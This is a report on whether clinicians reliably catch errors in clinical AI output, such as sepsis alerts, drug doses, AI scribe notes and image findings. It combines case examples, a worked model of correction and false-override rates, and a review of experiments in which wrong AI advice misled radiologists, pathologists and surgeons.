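# Can clinicians catch the errors of medical AI when the patient bears the harm?

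## Why the patient depends on the clinician's check

Clinical AI is software that turns medical data into a finding, risk score, recommendation or text for use in a patient's care. Usually, a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other health professional) assesses the output before anyone acts on it, and can change or reject it. This step is clinician review, which many writers call a "human in the loop". If the clinician accepts a wrong output, the person harmed is usually the patient, who in most cases never saw the output and could not have judged it.

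In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US physicians, 81% of respondents said they used AI at work, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. That figure covers any professional use, so the share who get treatment advice from AI is presumably lower.

### From an alert to a patient

*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026), in Scientific American, describes a case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is very important. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, followed protocol and told nurse Adam Hart to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous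 fluids.

Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a tube through which a machine cleans the blood when the kidneys cannot. He objected that her body might not cope with the usual large volume of fluid, some of which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without the extra fluid.

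If Hart had complied, the fluid would have gone into the vein of a woman whose body had little means of getting rid of it. She might have struggled to breathe, a risk that no one else in the room faced. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. Schellmann does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right and the protocol's treatment still wrong for her, so a clinician needed to check every step from the alert to the drip.

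A wrong drug dose can attract less attention on its way to the patient. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a medical search and decision-support tool, gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medication. The company says that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use the tool. If a doctor reads such a dose between appointments and prescribes it, the patient will receive it unless a pharmacist or nurse queries it. *Don't stop the heart*, an analysis of potassium dosing by AI, points out that even small errors in dosing potassium can cause lethal disturbances of the heart rhythm. A wrong dose on a screen also looks much like a right one. Hart had a catheter in front of him, but a doctor reading a wrong dose can check it only from memory or, if there is time, by looking it up elsewhere.

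### Who builds, installs, uses and suffers

Any such event involves four parties. A developer builds the system. An organisation, such as a hospital or general practice, buys and installs it and decides how staff should use it. A clinician reads the output and decides whether to act on it. The patient is the affected party, who is harmed if someone acts on wrong advice.

Fortune (2025) reported that a patient in London was invited to a diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary in the medical record falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also gave a fake hospital address. A practice in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had used Annie, a tool developed by Anima Health, to produce it. Any check the practice made had failed to stop the errors. Unusually, the patient saw the notes and realised that something was wrong. NHS officials called the incident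 a one-off human error, which attributes the failure to the person doing the checking and draws attention away from the software that invented the diagnosis.

How much of the burden each party should carry is disputed. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief from November 2026 that gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of the development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA represents physicians and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about control holds. The clinician did not choose the training data or the alert threshold, and often did not choose the product.

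By contrast, many everyday users of software suffer from its mistakes themselves. A driver whose navigation app leads to a closed bridge finds out on reaching it. A programmer who pastes in faulty code often sees the program crash. In both cases, the person who relied on the advice is the one affected by the mistake, knows where it came from and wants to avoid a repeat.

Clinicians get much less feedback about an AI tool's errors than they would if those errors harmed them. A patient who took the wrong dose may go home, fall ill a week later and go to another hospital. Or the patient may get worse in a way that the original illness explains just as well. In either case, the doctor may never learn of the error, and may trust the tool a little more after each case that seemed to go fine. Clinicians bear some legal and moral consequences when a patient is harmed, but the patient suffers the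 physical injury.

The patient isn't a reliable second check either. The London patient caught the error because it concerned a plain fact about the patient's own life. People generally know whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes, but not the right dose of a heart medicine or what a shadow on a scan means. Some patients arrive unconscious and can't check anything.

### What clinicians review, and what they can add

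The outputs differ a good deal, and so does the clinician's chance of catching an error in them.

Image findings are marks or judgments that an AI tool makes on a scan. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a benign cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor and the software use much the same image, but the doctor also draws on medical training and whatever else is known about the patient.

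Risk scores and alerts, like the one for sepsis, estimate the chance that something bad is happening or about to happen, but they may come with little explanation. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that alerts from a chest-worn sensor flagged changes in patients' vital signs without giving specifics. A nurse who gets such an alert has no specifics to check and must assess the patient from scratch. UC Davis Health piloted the sensor and chose not to adopt it, because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

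Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text, can suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it. Developers and researchers propose using them for triage, second opinions and listing the illnesses that might explain a patient's symptoms. Clinicians can examine the reasons an LLM gives, but these can be plausible even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Software also drafts notes and messages. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the record. Healthcare Dive warns that if the scribe leaves out a medicine the patient already takes, the patient could later suffer a harmful drug interaction. The clinician was in the room and is well placed to spot the omission, but only by checking the draft against their memory of the conversation. Drafted replies to patients' messages are harder to check in one respect, because the doctor may not have seen the patient for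 months. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics.

Some newer systems act with little human input, for example by adjusting a patient's oxygen flow, and a pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions. Physicians' associations have opposed removing human oversight there. If no clinician sees an output before it takes effect, the patient can't rely on a clinician's review.

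People usually think clinicians can correct a machine because clinicians have information the machine lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how patients answer questions and how they walk. Nurses interviewed for the same article mentioned the look and feel of a patient's skin. But a machine can also find information that a clinician has missed. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language, and one physician there reported that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file. So a clinician who overrules a system may have better evidence or may simply have read less of the chart.

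### Four terms for failed checking

Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence at hand warrants. The endocrinologist shows it by ordering a biopsy of a plainly benign cyst only because the software marked it as suspicious. An older, widely used definition by Mosier and colleagues stresses the search for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes their description of automated cues used as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On either definition, following a machine is not biased in itself. If the software has a better record than the doctor on nodules of this kind, deferring to it may be sensible, and one bad outcome is weak evidence of bias.

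Automation complacency means checking a system less closely than its failures require, typically because it has usually been right. For example, a radiologist who has agreed with several hundred "normal" results might only glance at the next scan. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, complacency is worse when clinicians are handling several tasks at once or reaching the end of a shift. It usually develops after a run of correct results, whereas a doctor can show automation bias on the first day with a new tool.

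The other two terms name the mistakes that follow. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, gives the example of a doctor who starts HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease in which early HIV treatment can provoke a dangerous immune reaction. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, electronic prescribing software that normally warns about dangerous drug combinations fails to flag one, and the doctor assumes from the lack of a warning that the combination is safe.

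Some authors define commission more narrowly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* limits it to clinicians who follow incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. The difference matters for patients because a clinician who already has contrary evidence could stop the error by using it, while one who doesn't could stop it only by looking for such evidence, and the advice may give no reason to look. From here on, this report uses the wider definition, which covers both cases.

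### The argument for clinician review

Errors in medicine long predate AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic error leaves 795,000 people in the United States dead or permanently disabled each year. Clinical AI is appealing partly because it might catch some of what clinicians miss. The hope is that clinicians will in turn catch the AI's errors, and regulators rely on this when they recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, explains the reasoning as being that humans bring professional judgement, context and accountability. But it also questions the belief that humans always get it right, because its own casework is evidence against it.

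AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this arrangement the "final filter", someone who used to make decisions and now reviews a machine's, often with limited insight into how the machine reached them. It adds that the arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, but that they do not always do so. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this assumption fragile. It combines several assumptions, and a person could reasonably accept some and doubt others. Five things have to be true for review to keep patients safe.

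1. The clinician can recognise wrong advice. Hart could, because he saw the catheter. A doctor who would have made the same mistake unaided has no way to notice it in the software's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes this point about LLMs that act as a second reader for doctors: the second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The same holds when the doctor is the second reader.

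2. The clinician goes on checking a system that is usually right. If a tool errs once in a hundred cases, a careful doctor will check ninety-nine correct answers for each wrong one. The better the tool, the longer the stretches in which checking turns up nothing.

3. The clinician leaves correct advice in place. Someone who rejected every sepsis alert would never give fluids because of a false one, and would also delay treatment for patients who urgently need it. Review has to tell good advice from bad, and suspicion alone won't do that.

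4. Ordinary work leaves time and authority for this. Hart had the knowledge but not the final word, and it took a physician within earshot to change the order. Time is as much of a problem. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

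5. The clinician has reason enough to make the effort although the harm falls on someone else. Conscience and professional duty supply some reason, and so does the fear of a lawsuit. These don't always point towards the patient's interest. In the thyroid example, a doctor who accepts a false alarm may put the patient through a needless biopsy, while a doctor who overrides the alarm must document and justify the decision and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

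The five premises must all hold at once, for the same patient in the same clinic. To catch a wrong dose, for example, a doctor needs both knowledge of the drug and enough time to check the prescription. Each premise can also be partly true, or more true of some kinds of output than others. A clinician can more easily correct an AI scribe's note about a conversation held ten minutes ago than a risk score with no explanation. The next section covers how to measure whether a clinician's review works, and the sections after it test the premises in the order given here.

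## What it means for a clinician's review to work

A hospital that wants to know whether clinician review protects its patients must first decide what to compare that review with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest two criteria in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI system. Review may count as a success if the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the clinician alone.

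The right comparison for judging a clinician's review depends on what would otherwise happen to the patient. If the hospital would let the software act alone, the comparison is with the software's own results, to see whether the clinician adds anything. A hospital whose doctors would otherwise work without the software needs to know whether introducing it has left patients worse off.

Review can meet one criterion and fail the other. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten trainees to diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and three months later with an AI system's answers. They were right in 64.1% of assessments alone and 90.1% with the AI, but the AI by itself was right on 95% of the images. Patients would therefore have received many more correct diagnoses than from unaided doctors, but slightly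 fewer than if nobody had reviewed the AI's output. Late in the heart-sound experiment, when the AI was often wrong, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they had done unaided.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and AI together outperform either alone, which would satisfy both of Schlicker's criteria. Synergy is hard to achieve. In a meta-analysis of 74 studies, re-examined in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

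### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose an AI system gives a wrong recommendation in a share $e$ of cases. The clinician replaces a share $d$ of these with a right decision (the correction rate), which leaves $e(1-d)$ of all cases wrong. In the other $1-e$ of cases the AI is right, but the clinician replaces a share $f$ of its recommendations with a wrong decision (the false override rate). That adds $(1-e)f$, so the final error rate is

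$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

Review beats the AI alone if this is smaller than $e$. Multiplying out gives $e - ed + f - ef < e$, which simplifies to $f < e(d+f)$, or

$$e > \frac{f}{d+f}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the AI's error rate is below it, the clinician introduces more errors than they correct.

For illustration, take a clinician who corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones. These are invented numbers. The break-even is 0.05/0.45, or 11.1%. Per 1,000 cases:

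| AI error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Errors the clinician corrects | Correct answers the clinician spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides only 5% of correct answers can still introduce more errors than they fix. At an AI error rate of 10%, there are nine correct answers for every wrong one, so even a small false override rate outweighs a fairly good correction rate. At an AI error rate of 2%, review triples the number of errors.

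Now suppose the same clinician, unaided, would get 15% of cases wrong, or 150 per 1,000. With the AI that errs 30% of the time, review ends in 215 errors, which is better than the AI's 300 but worse than the clinician's own 150. With the AI that errs 10% of the time, it ends in 105, which is better than the clinician's 150 but slightly worse than the AI's 100. At these rates, review beats the AI and at least matches the unaided clinician only if the AI's error rate is between 11.1% and about 18.2%. (The upper limit comes from setting the final error rate equal to 15%.)

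*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that publish enough data to calculate all of this for real clinicians. In it, 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and biopsy results determined the correct answers. The study breaks down 1,034 decisions by the endoscopist's reading without AI, the AI's prediction and the endoscopist's reading with AI. By these counts, the AI was wrong in 14.9% of cases. The endoscopists corrected 35.7% of its errors and ended up wrong in 18.8% of the cases it got right. That puts the break-even error rate at about 34%, more than twice the AI's actual rate. The final error rate was 25.5%, against 31.3% for the endoscopists unaided, so clinicians reviewing the AI's output were again more accurate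 than clinicians alone but less accurate than the AI alone.

In 154 of the 165 false overrides in that study, the endoscopist had the wrong diagnosis without the AI and kept it after seeing the AI's correct one. In the other 11, the endoscopist switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI was correct.

Yi and colleagues' counts imply a break-even of around 13%, compared with an AI error rate of 5%. The 13% is probably somewhat too high, because some clinicians read the same image differently three months later for reasons unrelated to the AI.

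### When some errors do more harm

Errors rarely matter equally to patients, though this section has so far counted them the same. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that if software that checks pills raises a false alarm, the pharmacist loses a little time, but if it misses a wrong pill, the patient may swallow it.

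Suppose that a missed AI error does five times the harm of a needless override. With the rates from the example and an AI that errs 10% of the time, the AI alone does 100 × 5 = 500 units of harm per 1,000 cases. With review, 60 missed errors do 300 units and 45 needless overrides do 45, for a total of 345. Review is now clearly worthwhile, although it raises the number of errors from 100 to 105. The AI error rate above which review reduces harm falls from 11.1% to about 2.4%. If the AI errs only 2% of the time, review slightly increases harm, from 100 units to 109.

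Weighting errors by harm can also make it better to leave the AI alone. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert, the delay may be far more dangerous than the extra tests that follow a false one. If a needless override does five times the harm of an uncaught AI error, review makes things worse even when the AI errs 30% of the time, with 355 units of harm compared with 300 without review. A hospital therefore can't use one break-even point for all its tools, or even for one tool that makes two kinds of mistake.

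Checking also takes time, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for in a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. If an error costs $L$ and a check costs $c$, the check is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than $c/L$. For a potassium dose, $L$ is so large that a small reduction in that chance justifies several minutes of checking, while a misspelt word in a clinic note may not justify any. A financial firm may bear both costs, but in a hospital the employer pays for the clinician's time and the patient bears most of the harm, so an employer that weighs only its own costs will provide too little checking.

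### Why the correction and false override rates vary

The worked example kept $d$ and $f$ fixed while the AI's error rate changed. In practice, clinicians' rates vary, so a rate measured in one study may not hold for another tool, or for the same tool on a busy night.

One reason clinicians miss the AI's errors is that cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, so a clinician may make the same error. In the Barrett's data, the unaided endoscopists were right about 69% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would also have been right about 69% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, but they were right on only 45.5% of them. When they saw the AI's wrong advice, this fell to the 35.7% correction rate above. Shared errors therefore account for about 23 percentage points of lost correction, and the drop after the endoscopists saw the advice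 accounts for about 10. The exact split is uncertain because the AI misjudged only a small number of videos.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study of 13 family doctors. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the software hid it. Both figures are adjusted, and the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors would probably have made many of these errors without seeing the suggestion, so the whole 55.8% should not be attributed to automation bias.

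Overlap between clinicians' errors and a model's may be hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and LLMs were strongly correlated on a forecasting benchmark and more weakly on a second set of tasks. Its theory predicts little or no gain from combining human and LLM judgments when their errors are correlated in this way. The researchers prompted the models to argue against the human view or to use different information, but this mostly failed to remove the correlation. The tasks were not medical, but the same problem would arise wherever doctors and models find the same cases hard.

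A clinician's trust in an AI affects both how often they correct its errors and how often they wrongly change its correct answers, usually in the same direction. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and how readily they call an output wrong (response bias). A clinician who becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling the outputs apart will correct more errors but also wrongly change more correct answers.

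The break-even depends only on the ratio of $f$ to $d$. If both double, to 10% and 80%, it stays at 11.1%, but the clinician's overrides correct twice as many errors and introduce twice as many. Doubling both rates reduces final errors from 215 to 130 with an AI that errs 30% of the time, but raises them from 61 to 102 with one that errs 2% of the time. In practice, clinicians who become more suspicious probably do worse than this, because people tend to reject the most obviously wrong outputs first and then start rejecting correct ones.

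The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were very suspicious of the AI. They kept their own diagnosis 85.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, who were mostly from nursing, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The two groups also differed in profession and task, so trust is only part of the explanation. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice.

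The AI's accuracy may also affect the share of its errors that clinicians catch. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, volunteers searched images for target letters while a mock AI system drew boxes around likely ones. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong letter. If clinicians behave like this, $d$ falls along with $e$. Suppose halving the AI's error rate from 10% to 5% lowers the correction rate from 40% to 20%. The number of AI errors that get past the clinician then falls by only a third, from 60 to 40 per 1,000 cases.

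Rarity alone may have a similar effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that mammogram readers missed more cancers when only 1% of cases contained one than when half did, even though the cancers were the same. The readers were looking for tumours, not AI errors, but the result is a reason to doubt correction rates from experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time.

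Workload probably lowers the correction rate too. *The PERFORM Study* found that residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time limits. They weren't reviewing an AI's answers, but a doctor who gets half the questions wrong is less able to correct an AI's errors. The effect on $f$ is harder to predict. A hurried doctor might accept everything, which would lower $f$, or dismiss alerts unread, which would raise it.

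### What an override rate leaves out

A hospital can learn very little from the override rate about whether review works, though the rate is easy to collect because software can log every override automatically. In the worked example, the AI errs 10% of the time and the clinician overrides it 85 times in 1,000 cases, a rate of 8.5%, with 40 of those overrides right and 45 wrong. A much better clinician could have the same override rate with every override right, which would leave 15 errors, and a hopeless one could have it with every override wrong, which would leave 185.

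In the ear study, senior trainees rejected the AI's answer 16% of the time when it differed from their first diagnosis, and junior trainees did so 20% of the time. The two groups would look much alike on a dashboard of rejection rates, but the seniors ended up with the right diagnosis in 46.7% of the cases where they rejected the AI's answer, and the juniors in only 16.7%.

Prescribing alerts in working hospitals show the same problem, because a very high override rate might mean that the clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found override rates as high as 96.2%. Clinicians were usually justified in dismissing some warnings, such as those about duplicate drugs, but much less often in dismissing warnings about kidney function or drug interactions. Inappropriate overrides were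 associated with a higher risk of harm from drugs.

An agreement rate has the same defect, and it also doesn't show whether the AI changed the clinician's mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right. In 20 of the experiments, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, so researchers could separate those who changed their minds from those who agreed all along. A clinic that shows the AI's output from the start can't separate them, because it has no record of what clinicians thought before they saw it.

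To estimate $d$ and $f$, a hospital needs to determine the right decision, from a biopsy, later follow-up or an independent panel, both for recommendations that clinicians accepted and for those they overrode. To compare review with unaided performance, it also needs some cases that clinicians decided without the AI. The more accurate the AI, the more cases the hospital needs to estimate how often clinicians correct its errors. If the AI errs 2% of the time, an audit of 1,000 recommendations will find about 20 errors. If clinicians corrected 8 of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

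## Whether clinicians recognise wrong advice

Researchers can rarely find enough known AI errors in a working clinic to measure how often its clinicians catch them, so they often write the wrong advice themselves, mix it with correct advice and see what clinicians do. They then know in advance which recommendations are wrong and can show the same ones to many people. The drawback is that they also choose the errors and how often they occur.

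### Planted errors in images and text

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

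The second figure in each pair is a correction rate, so the break-even formula gives a break-even error rate of about 51% for the inexperienced radiologists and 28% for the very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, so the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the suggestions alone, and the inexperienced ones did clearly worse.

Text from an LLM can mislead doctors too, even those with some training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025 and published in NEJM AI. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians,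 the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.

This gap of about 12 percentage points is the difference between physicians who received flawed AI advice and a control group that received correct AI advice. The trial didn't measure how physicians perform without AI, so it doesn't show how much the flawed advice lowered their scores. If they would have scored 85% unaided, the flawed advice lowered their scores by about 12 points. If they would have scored 75%, it lowered them very little, and most of the gap is the benefit that the control group got from correct advice.

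In another respect, the 12-point gap may understate the effect, because it is an average over all six cases and only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among those who read the flawed advice.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large the harm is. That seems true of both of these experiments, in which clinicians failed to correct a good deal of wrong advice, but which can't show how many of their mistakes the advice caused.

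### Comparing the same clinicians without AI

In a Swedish experiment, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*) asked 259 primary care doctors and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, an acute middle ear infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. The participants did this first alone and then, straight afterwards, with suggestions the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's. The suggestions were right for 18 images and wrong for three.

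On those three images, accuracy fell from 41% to 25% after participants saw the wrong suggestions. The suggestions led them to abandon 174 (54%) of the 322 correct judgements they had made unaided a few minutes earlier.

Without the first round, though, the harm would have looked much larger. In the second round, participants were right 83% of the time when the suggestion was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 58 percentage points. That gap has three parts:

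- 26 points come from the images themselves. Even alone, participants were right on only 41% of the three images, compared with 67% of the other 18.
- 16 points come from good advice, which raised accuracy on the 18 images from 67% to 83%.
- 16 points come from wrong advice, which lowered accuracy on the three images from 41% to 25%.

Wrong advice therefore explains just over a quarter of the gap. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment may also combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Separating these effects requires knowing how the same radiologists rated the same images without advice.

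### Errors that real systems made

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a working AI model made by itself. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and two weeks later with the model's estimate. A genetic test of a tumour needs a minimum share of tumour cells, which the study set at 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample below that minimum, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

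In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% line alone ended up on the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right. In 29 other cases, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used it.

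The study also helps to explain how an expert can be sceptical of an AI and still repeat its error. If $w$ is the weight the expert gives to the AI's estimate, then

$$\text{final estimate} = (1-w) \times \text{own estimate} + w \times \text{AI estimate}.$$

On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, which makes $w$ about 0.5. Suppose that an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI's estimate is 36%. Moving halfway takes the expert to 28%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, so the patient's sample still goes for a test that may not work on it.

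*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a much more accurate system, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 93 of these, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93, so only 12 changed from right to wrong with the AI. Over the whole trial, 477 readings changed from wrong to right.

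These 12 readings should be compared with the number of cases in which the pathologists' unaided diagnosis was correct. That number is at most 39 of the 120, since they had been wrong by themselves in at least 81. Wrong advice therefore overturned at least 31% of their correct diagnoses in these cases (12 of 39), and the true share could be close to the 54% in the eardrum experiment. The pathologists lost few correct diagnoses mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, and because they had often been wrong by themselves when it was.

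### Surgeons and incision lines

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an article in a surgical newsletter, describes a controlled experiment in which 19 surgeons judged AI overlays suggesting where to cut. They accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Someone who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad would accept both at the same rate, and the surgeons' rates were only 16 points apart. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted 50% of wrong recommendations and about 84% of correct ones, a gap of 34 points. Right and wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to tell apart in the surgeons' task.

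Overlays can also help surgeons choose safer incisions. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) showed 20 surgeons videos of operations for stomach cancer and asked them to draw the best incision line, first unaided and then with software that marked the pancreas and nearby blood vessels. With the markings, the odds that expert judges rated a line as unsafe fell by three quarters. Some of that improvement may come from seeing the same case twice.

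The software's outlines were far from exact. For the common hepatic artery, the software's outline and an expert's overlapped on only 28% of the area they covered together. The surgeons still benefited, perhaps because a rough outline showed them where to look and they could then see the artery for themselves. The system marked only anatomy, and the surgeons decided where to cut. An overlay that proposes the incision may be harder to question because it gives the surgeon a finished answer.

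### The effect of experience

Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced radiologists did. This could mean that experience makes people more resistant to bad advice, or only that experienced people know more of the answers. Hedman and colleagues' results help separate these explanations because they include each group's unaided accuracy on the three images with wrong suggestions.

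| Group | Right alone | Right with the wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

The most experienced doctors had twice the students' correction rate, but they lost about as many points of accuracy to the wrong advice, so most of their advantage was there before they saw it. They were somewhat more resistant in relative terms, keeping 64% of their unaided accuracy while the students kept 49%. With only three images and 34 doctors in the top group, small differences mean little.

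Experience made more difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of brain scans in which the software sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Some of the false marks were on unusual but harmless artery shapes. A reader who has seen many such shapes can dismiss the mark at once, but a beginner may not know what else the shape could be. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the result doesn't show that false marks never mislead experts.

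Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). So someone with over 15 years' experience would still have moved a good part of the way towards a wrong estimate.

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each with written advice. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis in both of those cases. About 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected the wrong advice both times. The wrong advice misled some radiologists both times even though their overall accuracy was high. No personal characteristic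 that the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow the wrong advice.

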